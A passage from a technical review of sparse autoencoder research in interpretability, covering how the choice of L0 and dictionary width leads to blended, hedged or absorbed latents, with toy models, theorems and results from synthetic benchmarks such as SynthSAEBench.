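The two-feature example suggests why an L0 that is too high does less harm. The true L0 is 0.6, because 40 percent of inputs have one active feature and 10 percent have two. If the SAE can use more latents than that on average, the correct dictionary still reconstructs every input perfectly, but so do some wrong ones. Suppose the first latent is correct, $f_1$, but the second is $f_2 - 0.2 f_1$. An input of $f_2$ alone then needs the second latent at strength 1 and the first at strength 0.2 to cancel the $-0.2 f_1$. The reconstruction is exact, and the average number of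 active latents is 0.8. With an L0 of 1.0, both latents can be wrong, as $f_1 - 0.2 f_2$ and $f_2 - 0.2 f_1$, and the reconstruction is still exact.

When L0 is too high, a wrong dictionary can have reconstruction error as low as the correct one, so training may or may not find the correct one. When L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary has lower error than the correct one, so training that minimizes the error well will find a wrong dictionary.

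### A correct dictionary with the worse error

To measure that incentive, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the SAE they had trained at an L0 of 5 with a ground-truth SAE limited to the same L0. On 100,000 synthetic inputs, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, 44 percent lower than the ground-truth SAE's 4.88. The ground-truth SAE leaves out about six of the 11 features active on an average input, and each omission adds the square of that feature's strength to the squared error. The trained SAE has a lower error because its blended latents recover part of what is missing.

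They then repeated the comparison across a range of L0 values, keeping the ground-truth SAE's encoder and decoder fixed. At every L0 below 11, the trained SAE reconstructed the inputs better than the ground-truth SAE did, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents barely resembled any true feature.

This result undermines the usual plots of error against L0, in which a lower curve is taken to mean a better training method. A method that always returned the correct dictionary would have a higher curve than existing methods at every L0 below the true one, so a researcher who trusted the plot would reject it. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the L0 values people use are too low, which the toy model cannot show.

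People who inspect latents want each one to stand for a concept, so for them it is a fault if a latent's meaning changes with the L0. One might still object to the comparison with the ground-truth SAE at an L0 of 5, since nobody designed that SAE to describe 11 features with five latents. Someone who only wanted the best five-part summary of each activation could reasonably choose the blended latents.

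Reconstruction error can also be a poor guide to whether an SAE's latents are correct when L0 is high. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an experiment on a small network that squeezes 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The experiment tested how many of those 22 were recovered by SAEs with 128 latents, counting a feature as recovered if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with some latent. The table gives the results for three of the L1 SAEs and one TopK SAE.

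| Design | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Among the L1 SAEs, both error and recovery fell as L0 rose. The TopK SAE had about a tenth of the error of the nearest L1 SAEs but recovered no more features. TopK had lower error at a given L0 throughout, yet its recovery fell with rising L0 along a curve similar to that of the L1 SAEs. These SAEs have four times as many latents as there are features, and the extra latents may cause some of the loss in recovery.

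SAE designs can also rank differently on latent quality and reconstruction. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of larger synthetic tests, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on latent quality, while Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction.

Plots of error against L0 are still the right measure for someone who wants to replace a model's activations with reconstructions and lose as little as possible. A low error doesn't prove that the latents are right, but a large one can reveal a problem. In the toy model, a correct dictionary has no error once L0 reaches the true value, so a large error at an L0 above that value means that something is wrong, such as missing latents or poor training.

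### Approaching the true L0 from above

An SAE trained with too low an L0 can keep incorrect latents even after L0 is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model, changing L0 steadily over the first 25,000 steps and then holding it at the correct value of 11 for the last 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

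The researchers take this to mean that the latents learned at a low L0 sit in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. Squared error shapes those latents when too few can be active, but it puts no comparable pressure on the dictionary when more can be active than needed. This fits the two-feature example, where the wrong dictionaries at a high L0 are no better than the correct one and need more active latents. Their error becomes higher than the correct dictionary's as soon as fewer latents can be active. The experiment does not show that the damage is permanent, because 5,000 steps is a short time to recover and the researchers tried only one rising schedule. Starting high is still an easy precaution if L0 must change during training.

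At least one published recipe already brings L0 down to its final value from far above, though as a side effect. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how Anthropic's interpretability team trains JumpReLU SAEs. The team sets the encoder biases so that roughly 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start, which is meant to avoid dead latents, then raises the sparsity penalty linearly from zero over the whole of training.

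### Why JumpReLU SAEs settle near the true L0

The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE doesn't fix L0, so these SAEs can show whether training finds the right L0 on its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature model using the loss from Anthropic's recipe and varied the penalty coefficient. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of coefficients instead of falling steadily as the coefficient rose.

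The form of the penalty helps to explain this. For a latent with activation $a_i$ and a decoder direction of length 1, Conerly and colleagues charge

$$\lambda \tanh(4\,a_i)$$

This penalty rises quickly with the activation and then levels off. An activation of 1 adds $0.999\lambda$ and an activation of 3 adds barely more, so the total is close to $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. For the two-feature example, the table uses a penalty of exactly $\lambda$ per active latent.

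| Latents | Average number active | Squared error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 + 0.414 f_2$ (rescaled to length 1) and $f_2$, one firing at a time | 0.5 | 0.059 | $0.059 + 0.5\lambda$ |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0.6 | 0 | $0.6\lambda$ |
| $f_1$ and $f_2 - 0.2 f_1$ | 0.8 | 0 | $0.8\lambda$ |
| $f_1 - 0.2 f_2$ and $f_2 - 0.2 f_1$ | 1.0 | 0 | $\lambda$ |

With any positive penalty $\lambda$, the correct dictionary has a lower loss than the wrong ones that use extra latents. The blend that uses one fewer latent on a tenth of the inputs has a lower loss than the correct dictionary only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.59, because it reduces the average penalty by $0.1\lambda$ but adds 0.059 to the error. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.59, the correct dictionary has the lowest loss in the table, and L0 stays at 0.6. A fixed limit on L0 has no such range, since the SAE must stay within the limit however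 much error that causes.

The flat stretch depends on a clear gap between zero and the strengths of the real features, which are all 1 in this example. If strengths ran all the way down to zero, as they might in a language model, each increase in the penalty would make a few more weak features not worth representing, and L0 would decline gradually. The toy result is therefore weak evidence that a JumpReLU SAE would find the right L0 in a language model by itself.

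The result also depends more on the training recipe than on JumpReLU itself. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post written alongside the paper, calls the effect a "snap" to the correct L0 and adds that SAEs with an L1 penalty show it far more consistently. The post's author had never got Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU training method to work in a toy model. With language models, that method needed about two billion tokens, and the penalty coefficient seemed to have no effect for the first billion or so. One difference between the recipes is that the threshold's training signal reaches all the SAE's parameters in Anthropic's, but only the thresholds in the original. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect that this helps the SAE coordinate its thresholds with its other parameters.

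### When the correct L0 is not enough

In these toy models, each feature is a single direction, all the directions are perpendicular, and the SAE has exactly one latent per feature. Perpendicular directions make encoding easy because the other features don't affect the dot product with a given feature's direction. In a language model that packs many features into few dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular.

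*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more crowded case, with 3,200 features placed at random in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active on 0.625 percent of inputs, independently of the rest, so the true L0 was 20. The SAEs had the correct width, 3,200 latents, and the correct target L0, 20. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, but only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, while a plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

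Hedging through correlated features cannot explain these failures, since the features were independent. Crowding is the more likely cause. By a rough calculation, when 20 random directions are active in 100 dimensions, their sum's dot product with an inactive direction has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. Several dozen of the 3,180 inactive features would therefore appear to have a strength of 1 or more, about as much as a typical active one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on each input, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. This complicates the case for BatchTopK, which did better when the features were perpendicular because it lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. The 0.8 threshold is also lenient, because both latents in the two-feature example would pass it with a cosine similarity of 0.97, despite being tilted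 by 13 degrees.

When the features had widely different frequencies, which is closer to what people find in language models, TopK recovered only 43 percent of them and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A correct L0, which was enough in the uncrowded toy model, was far from enough here.

The right L0 also depends on which features have latents, and so on the SAE's width. In the 50-feature model, an average input activates 11 features, and the 25 most common features account for about 69 percent of all activity. An SAE with 25 latents that represented exactly those features would therefore need an L0 of about 7.6. Chanin and colleagues found that missing latents also cause blending, so even at that L0 the SAE could not be expected to recover its features cleanly. Someone who trains an SAE on a language model cannot calculate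 the right L0 this way, because they don't know how many features there are or how often each is active.

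## General theorems, and a test of whether training obeys them

Small examples can show that a blended latent lowers the loss, but not how generally this happens. Classical dictionary learning, the older mathematics behind SAEs, covers a favourable case. If every input is a sum of a few dictionary directions, and the combinations are varied enough, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its directions (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that the global minima of the loss correspond to correct recovery under conditions on sparsity, width and the activation function.

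Features in a real network co-occur too much for the classical guarantee to apply. One open problem Levine lists is determining when every minimum of an SAE's loss recovers the true directions and when it merges co-occurring ones. Several papers from 2026 answer parts of this problem.

### Merging without any fault in training

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, shows that an SAE's loss can favour merging features, or splitting one feature among several latents. It analyses the loss over the whole population of inputs, so neither failed training nor a shortage of data can explain the result. The analysis depends on how much of the signal projects onto a candidate direction above the sparsity threshold.

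A single latent with an L1 penalty and no decoder bias shows why this can favour merging. Suppose the loss is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the activation. For an input $x$ and a latent with unit direction $d$, the best activation is $x \cdot d - \lambda$, or zero if that is negative. Using the latent then lowers the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(x \cdot d - \lambda)^2$. Now take two perpendicular features of strength 1, each alone on a fraction $a$ of inputs and both present on a fraction $q$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the average savings are

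$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.81a + 0.81q) \;\text{ for } f_1, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.74a + 1.73q) \;\text{ for the even mixture.}$$

The mixture saves more once $q$ exceeds about 8 percent of $a$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the threshold is about 21 percent. Below these thresholds, the best direction is closer to $f_1$, but it still tilts slightly towards $f_2$ if the two features ever occur together.

The workshop paper attributes absorption and differences between random seeds to the order in which latents form, because each latent changes what is left for the next to explain. It also shows that a latent can recover a feature's direction without recovering the inputs on which the feature is active, and vice versa. A hedged parent latent may recover only the inputs, while an absorbed parent latent may recover only the direction.

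### More directions than latents

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about SAEs of any size that have too few latents. They study models that map images and captions into one space, where a concept such as "elephant" can have one direction for images and another for text. When each of $n$ concepts has both, there are $2n$ directions. The theorem assumes that features are independent and very rare, that only the most active latent fires, and that each latent encodes and decodes with the same direction and no bias.

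As features become rarer, almost every input that contains anything contains just one feature. Each direction then contributes to the loss only the part of it that its closest latent misses. If there are at least $2n$ latents, every direction can have its own. With $m < 2n$ latents, minimizing the loss amounts to sorting the directions into groups $A_1, \dots, A_m$, one per latent, so as to maximize

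$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_{\max}\Big(\sum_{i \in A_j} w_i\, \phi_i \phi_i^\top\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature direction, $w_i$ is the feature's average squared strength when active, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Each latent points along the top eigenvector of its group if that eigenvector has no negative dot product with the group's directions.

For two directions with $w_i = 1$ and cosine similarity $\rho$, the largest eigenvalue is $1 + \rho$, so merging them loses $1 - \rho$. So if all features are equally strong, an SAE that is one latent short merges the two closest directions, even if they represent unrelated concepts.

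This theorem assumes independent features that almost never fire together, so correlation plays no part in it. Instead, the angles between feature directions determine which features get blended. When only one latent fires, its best direction is the top eigenvector of the inputs it handles, whether those inputs each combine several features or contain separate features with similar directions. The same rule underlies the earlier calculation for a parent and child with one latent.

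Lee and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic embeddings, using TopK with several active latents, biases, and separate encoders and decoders. An SAE shared between images and text tended to collapse matching directions that were close but not identical. Two separate SAEs, each with half as many latents, avoided this. The theorem's main prediction thus seems to hold outside its strict assumptions.

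### When a small dictionary still finds the common features

A shortage of latents need not spoil the whole dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a small SAE with the correct L0 still recovers the most common features. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. For an SAE with $m$ latents, let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions over all features except the $m$ most common. The theorem guarantees recovery of every feature with

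$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

A feature is recovered here if some latent fires on nearly the same inputs and has a cosine similarity with the feature above a chosen threshold, which can be any value below 1. The constant $C$ depends on this threshold, but not on the width or the total number of features.

The theorem assumes that every input has the same number of active features and that the SAE may use that many latents. No feature may depend too closely on another, so each must sometimes be active without the other. The strengths of active features must vary freely, and the SAE's loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible.

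The proof starts with all the inputs that contain a particular set of features. As their strengths vary, these inputs fill a region with one dimension per feature. An SAE with low loss must reconstruct most of this region with the same number of latents, and it cannot switch to very different latents between neighbouring inputs. So some patch of the region must use a single set of latents, and these must span nearly the same subspace as the features. Comparing sets that share just one feature then isolates that feature's direction. Peng and colleagues had the proofs checked in Lean, a formal proof language.

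If a feature's frequency falls as the inverse square of its rank, the guarantee for a dictionary of 10,000 latents covers only about the 100 most common features, up to a constant factor. Simulations recovered a much larger share of the features.

The theorem is consistent with hedging because its guarantee applies only to features that are frequent compared with the combined frequency of all features that lack a latent. In the earlier toy model with one latent, $f_1$ was active on 25 percent of inputs and the missing feature on 20 percent, which is far too close for the guarantee to apply. A cosine similarity slightly below 1 also allows a latent to contain a small amount of other features. The theorem does limit how far hedging can spread, since a long tail of missing features can't badly distort a latent whose own feature is much more common than the whole tail.

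For parents and children, Peng and colleagues prove only that latents fire on the right inputs. The directions are not unique, because for any $t \ge 0$

$$z_1 f_1 + z_2 f_2 = (z_1 + t z_2)\, f_1 + z_2\, (f_2 - t f_1)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the strengths of the parent and child. Both sides use two latents, active on the same inputs. A child's latent can therefore contain a negative amount of its parent even when width and L0 are both correct.

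Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. But a cosine similarity of 0.7 counted as a match, so an even mixture of two perpendicular features would match either one. Although the result is good evidence that the directions are stable across SAE sizes, it is therefore weak evidence that each latent represents a single feature.

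One of their examples, which covers the prefix "a" and four of its two-letter children, shows both kinds of fault in turn. They described the latents of smaller SAEs as combinations of directions from the largest one.

| Latents | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 512 | One latent for "a", with 0.91 of the "a" direction, 0.11 of "as" and 0.08 of "ab" |
| 2,048 | Separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each with about 0.35 of the "a" direction, and an "a" latent that fires on only 24 to 39 percent of their inputs |
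| 131,072 | Separate latents for "a" and each child, with the "a" latent firing on at least 93 percent of each child's inputs |

The 512-latent SAE seems to show hedging, and the 2,048-latent SAE seems to show absorption. The largest SAE's latents supplied the reference directions, so their directions are pure by construction, but their firing is an empirical result. L0 also rose with width, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same L0 as the largest, the temporary loss of the "a" latent disappeared, so low L0 was probably a bigger cause of the loss than width.

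### How many concepts a dictionary can hold

Width limits a dictionary less if several latents together may stand for a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and match it to the inputs on which a chosen group of latents all fire. If each concept needs its own group of at most $k_c$ latents, an SAE with $d$ latents can hold at most

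$$\sum_{j=1}^{k_c} \binom{d}{j}$$

concepts, where $k_c$ is no larger than $d$. The proof simply counts the available groups. A hundred latents can hold 100 concepts singly, or 5,050 if pairs are allowed. This is only an upper limit, since many groups may never fire together or may pick out the same inputs.

In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' experiments with overlapping clusters of points in a plane, concepts were hard to tell apart at a low L0. At an L0 near 2, 59 percent of concepts in ReLU SAEs and 76 percent in TopK SAEs shared the set of inputs for their group of latents with another concept. At an L0 near 64, about three-quarters of concepts had a set that contained no other whole concept. With more latents active, the joint descriptions were sharper even where single latents stayed broad. This does not help someone who reads latents one at a time, so the capacity limit does not remove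 the problem of mixing.

### The prediction for nested features

Levine's research agenda, Math for AI Safety (MAIS), includes a result about one parent feature, one child feature and two latents. According to Plascencia, who tested the result, it says that with an L1 penalty and the best possible activations for every input, the optimal dictionary has one latent along the parent and the other along the joint direction, $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

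The agenda calls this merging, but it is absorption in the sense used here. It lowers the loss in the same way, by reducing the total activation. *C²R* (2026) proves that both L1 and TopK similarly favor absorption over the ideal dictionary whenever reconstruction is equally good.

The agenda also specifies a large experiment to find out when SAEs recover features and when they merge them. Plascencia generated inputs from 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. Each ordinary feature was active on one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. The features formed 128 pairs, and in a nested pair the child was active on one in 32 of its parent's inputs. The full design has 165 combinations of the share of nested pairs, the L1 coefficient and the width. Plascencia ran ten of them with the specified training method, with 20 random starts each.

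The criteria were fixed in advance. Full recovery required every feature to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. To count as merged, a latent had to lie within 0.05 of a combination of just two features, with a coefficient of at least 0.1 for each and a cosine similarity of at most 0.90 with either.

None of the 200 SAEs met either criterion. The table gives averages for seven of the ten combinations. "Best cosine" is the median, across features, of the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent. The last two columns are counts converted from Plascencia's densities.

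| Nested pairs | L1 coefficient | Latents | Best cosine | Features matched | Active latents | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0% | 123 | 8.0 |
| Half | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 0% | 80 | 6.1 |
| Half | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.1% | 78 | 6.1 |
| Half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 0.5% | 115 | 6.1 |
| Half | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0% | 122 | 6.1 |
| All | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0% | 115 | 4.1 |
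| Half | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 3.6% | 120 | 6.1 |

A rough calculation gives a best cosine of about 0.34 for 256 random latents, so training moved the dictionaries towards the features, but not far. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. Half the squared error averaged at most 0.0056 per input, while a single active feature has a squared length of at least 1. Plascencia calls this outcome a "diffuse phase".

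Plascencia doubled the number of updates for the combination with the best cosine, which raised the cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary minibatch training, which uses a small random sample of inputs at each step, reached 0.739 about 64 times faster. This made it practical to run all 165 combinations, and the resulting 3,300 SAEs again included no full recoveries and no merges. Full recovery was impossible in 1,100 of them because they had only 128 latents.

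Doubling the width had the clearest benefit. With half the pairs nested and an L1 coefficient of 0.001, going from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. Nesting made little difference, but nesting a feature also makes it 32 times rarer, which confounds the comparison.

### What the null result contradicts

Plascencia's results show that a trained SAE can't be assumed to match the optimal dictionary from a two-feature theorem, but not that training failed to find the best solution available to the SAE. The theorem assumes the best possible activations for each input, whereas an SAE must compute them with a one-layer encoder. That is hard in such a crowded space, where inactive features can appear active, as in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. The workshop paper also describes the limits on what a one-layer ReLU encoder can represent as a separate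 obstacle to recovery.

The criterion for a merge is also much stricter than the one for recovery. A latent counts as matching a feature if it is within about 0.31 of the line through that feature, but it counts as merging two features only if it is within 0.05 of the plane they span. A latent that mixes three features, or two features and some noise, would usually count as neither a match nor a merge.

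Varying strengths make a merge even harder to detect. The joint direction suits features of equal strength, but here the child can be twice as strong as its parent. With perpendicular features, a child's latent along $f_2 + t f_1$ allows exact reconstruction of every joint input only if $t$ is at most 0.5, because a larger $t$ would sometimes require a negative activation from the parent's latent. At $t = 0.5$, the latent's cosine similarity with the child is 0.894, just below the limit of 0.90. The L1 penalty favours a slightly larger $t$, so most fully absorbed pairs should still fall below the limit, but only by a small margin.

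The test cannot detect hedging in the nested pairs. If a child feature occurs one time in 32 when its parent does and has no latent of its own, the parent's latent should include only about 0.03 of the child's direction. This is well below the required 0.1, and the latent's cosine similarity with the parent would be above 0.999, so the test would count a perfectly trained, perfectly hedged latent as a success. The absence of merges in the 1,100 narrow SAEs is more relevant to Lee and colleagues' theorem, which predicts merging between neighbouring directions. However, that theorem assumes that features almost never occur together.

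The best clue to what happened is that the number of active latents exceeded the number of dimensions, 64, in all ten combinations. Any input in a 64-dimensional space can be written as a combination of 64 independent directions, so an SAE with this many active latents can reconstruct the data well without finding the features. This resembles the toy models in which L0 was too high and wrong dictionaries reconstructed as well as the correct one. It is nearly the opposite of the shortage of latents that causes hedging.

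Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the number of active latents from 78 to 122, so a larger coefficient was not a simple remedy. The increase may have occurred because the penalty depends on the size of activations, while every activation above $10^{-8}$ counted as active. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about SAEs that control L0 directly.

The deciding run would use the same data and 256 latents, but fix L0 at the true value, which is 8.0 with no nesting, 6.1 with half the pairs nested and 4.1 with all nested. BatchTopK can match these averages exactly. Plain TopK is also worth running because it recovered nearly all the features in Korznikov and colleagues' crowded test. If the SAEs recovered the features without nesting and learned joint directions with nesting, the excess of active latents would explain Plascencia's result and the MAIS prediction would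 stand. If their latents stayed diffuse, crowding or the encoder would be the likelier cause.

Testing hedging as well would require more frequent child features and fewer latents. The test would also need to report how much of each feature every latent contains, instead of a pass or fail. This would not take long, since 20 of Plascencia's minibatch runs took less than ten minutes in total.

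## A narrow dictionary on a large synthetic model

Plascencia's nested features were too rare to show hedging. *SynthSAEBench* has more frequent child features, and its SAEs have only 4,096 latents to represent activations generated from 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect every SAE on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

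### The data and the SAEs

The researchers generated the features as random directions in 768 dimensions, then used optimization to push them slightly apart. With about 21 features per dimension, some overlap is unavoidable, and the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

Each feature has a base rate, the share of inputs on which it is active, ranging from 40 percent for the most common feature to 0.05 percent for the rarest. To make an input, the generator draws a random number for every feature and activates those whose number exceeds a threshold set by the feature's base rate. Weak random correlations between these numbers make some features occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Active features mostly have strengths of 4 to 5.

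The 10,880 features with the highest base rates form 128 trees. Each tree has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and a parent can have at most one active child at a time. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. The true L0 is 34.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value. For the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller kept adjusting the sparsity penalty to reach the chosen L0, so the results can't show whether JumpReLU SAEs settle at a suitable L0 on their own, as they did in the 50-feature toy model.

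### Scoring directions and firing separately

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the features. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total cosine similarity (again ignoring sign) is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over all pairs.

F1 measures whether the latents fire on the right inputs. Each latent counts as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision is the fraction of the latent's firings where the feature is active, and recall is the fraction of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give 0.72. The benchmark averages F1 over latents, which gives a rare feature as much weight as a common one.

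A blended decoder direction lowers MCC directly, but F1 is lower only if the encoder also makes the latent fire on the wrong inputs.

### The right L0 for a quarter of the features

As in the 50-feature toy model, an SAE with fewer latents than features needs an L0 below the true L0, which is 34 here. If the 4,096 latents represent the 4,096 most frequent features, the appropriate L0 is the average number of those features active per input.

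Adding up their base rates gives about 40, which is too high because siblings exclude each other. The generator partly compensates by activating children more readily, so most active parents have exactly one active child. An active root therefore usually has a chain of three active descendants. The table gives a rough estimate on this basis, assuming that base rates fall with the square root of rank and are rescaled linearly to the published range.

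| Features | Number | Active per input | Number among the top 4,096 | Active per input among the top 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 8.2 | 128 | 8.2 |
| Children | 512 | 7.3 | 512 | 7.3 |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | 7.3 | 2,048 | 7.3 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 7.2 | 1,408 | 2.3 |
| Outside the trees | 5,504 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16,384 | 34.5 | 4,096 | 25.1 |

The total for all features is close to the true L0 of 34, and the documentation for *SynthSAEBench* also gives about 25 for the top 4,096. A quarter of the features account for nearly three-quarters of the activity. An SAE that represented exactly these features would need an L0 of about 25, leaving about nine active features per input without a latent. By the same calculation, doubling the width to 8,192 would raise the suitable L0 only to about 29, because the added features are rare.

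### What happened as L0 changed

The documentation gives exact scores at two values of L0. Matching Pursuit, one of the five designs, picks latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained.

| Design | F1 at L0 20 | F1 at L0 25 | MCC at L0 20 | MCC at L0 25 | Variance explained at L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 77.9% |
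| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 79.5% |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 79.2% |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 76.5% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 83.5% |

A Matryoshka SAE had the best F1 at any L0, about 0.88. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes with the correct labels for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, and these probes had an average F1 of 0.974. Like an ordinary SAE latent, each probe takes a dot product with one direction and applies a threshold. So this kind of detector can work well despite the overlap between features, but training an SAE without labels does not find detectors as good.

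Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, as researchers had already seen in language models. Precision falls quickly because most of the features are rare. The grandchildren and great-grandchildren among the top 4,096 are each active on about 0.3 percent of inputs on average. If an SAE has five more active latents per input than necessary, and the extra activations are spread evenly across latents, each latent fires wrongly on another 0.12 percent of inputs. Even with perfect recall, a typical latent would then have a precision of about 71 percent and an F1 of about 0.83.

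*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a later audit, compared both scores across the full range of L0. For Matryoshka SAEs, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30, which fits the estimate for the top 4,096 features. For the other designs, F1 generally fell as L0 rose from 15, although it barely changed for Matching Pursuit between 20 and 25. The benchmark's documentation attributes the better scores at 20 to feature absorption, which reduces the number of active latents an SAE needs. Any left over can fire wrongly. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption, so they should need an L0 closer to 25.

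Unlike F1, MCC rose gently or levelled off as L0 increased, so it gives no reason to prefer the lower values. Between an L0 of 20 and 25, the F1 of BatchTopK SAEs fell by 0.087 while their MCC rose by 0.005. The drop in F1 therefore came from latents firing too often, not from worse directions. The best L0 depends on the SAE's purpose as well as its width. Someone who wants detectors might choose a lower L0 than someone who wants accurate directions for steering.

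### How much of the error comes from narrow width

A later experiment kept the width at 4,096 but changed the training method and the encoder. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's developers had Anthropic's Claude try to raise the scores, using its own ideas and some of the developer's. The changes included starting with a high L0 and lowering it, and adding a second encoding step that uses the reconstruction error to correct the first. Together, the changes raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84.

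Narrow width therefore cannot be the main reason for the original F1 scores. The accurate detection surprised the developer, who had expected hedging to prevent it. But when a missing child leaks into its parent's encoder, it does not make the parent's latent fire on any wrong input. Also, most of the missing activity here comes from great-grandchildren whose parents do have latents.

Bussmann reported an even higher F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which turns off any active latent that contributes too little to the reconstruction. This removed about a third of the active latents, which is further evidence that unneeded firings were a large part of the problem. Both efforts optimized the score on a single synthetic model, so some of the improvement may be specific to it.

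Width has a clearer effect on directions. In a comment under *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the developer describes training a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true feature activations, which removes encoder error. Its MCC was only about 0.87. The best MCC in the table is 0.793, so more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score remains even with the true activations.

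Hedging probably accounts for only part of that remainder. In the ideal dictionary, 1,696 grandchildren have a latent but have four children that do not. Each of these children is active on slightly less than a quarter of its parent's inputs, and never without the parent. The least-squares formula for a single latent predicts that the parent's latent contains about 0.22 of each child, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the parent. The other latents should be almost pure, so the average cosine similarity would be about 0.96.

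The further drop to 0.87 may come from incomplete training. Parents and children are active together so often that moving part of one direction into the other barely changes the loss, so training could take a long time to separate them.

Most of these errors barely affect reconstruction. Based on the published rates and strengths, the 4,096 most frequent features should account for roughly 77 percent of the variance. A decoder with the predicted hedging would raise this to about 80 percent. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reached 79 to 80 percent at an L0 of 25 with much less accurate directions, so they would look close to ideal if judged by reconstruction alone.

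### Correlation, overlap and dead latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the random correlations while holding L0 at 25. Stronger correlation raised the explained variance of every design except Matryoshka and slightly lowered F1. They see the better reconstruction as consistent with the mixing of correlated features, and they attribute the Matryoshka exception to dead latents.

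This is weak evidence for hedging, because the effect on MCC was mixed and hedging should lower it. Correlation also changes the variance of the data, so a fairer test would compare each trained SAE with a ground-truth SAE on the same data.

Almost all the hedging in the standard benchmark should come from the hierarchy, because the random correlations are probably too weak to cause much. A typical correlation between two of the generator's random numbers is about 0.05. Features outside the trees are each active on about 0.08 percent of inputs on average, and this correlation makes two of them occur together about 1.8 times as often as by chance. If only one of the two had a latent, the least-squares formula predicts that the latent would contain about 0.0006 of the other, compared with 0.22 for a missing child.

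Overlap between feature directions had a larger effect than correlation. The researchers varied the overlap by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping all 16,384 features. More overlap reduced the explained variance of every design except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Its more flexible encoder can use overlapping directions to reconstruct features that its latents do not represent. This may also be how it explained 83.5 percent of the variance in the standard benchmark, more than the estimate for an ideal hedged dictionary. Overlap could cause such errors even if every feature were independent, so a mixed latent is not by itself evidence of hedging.

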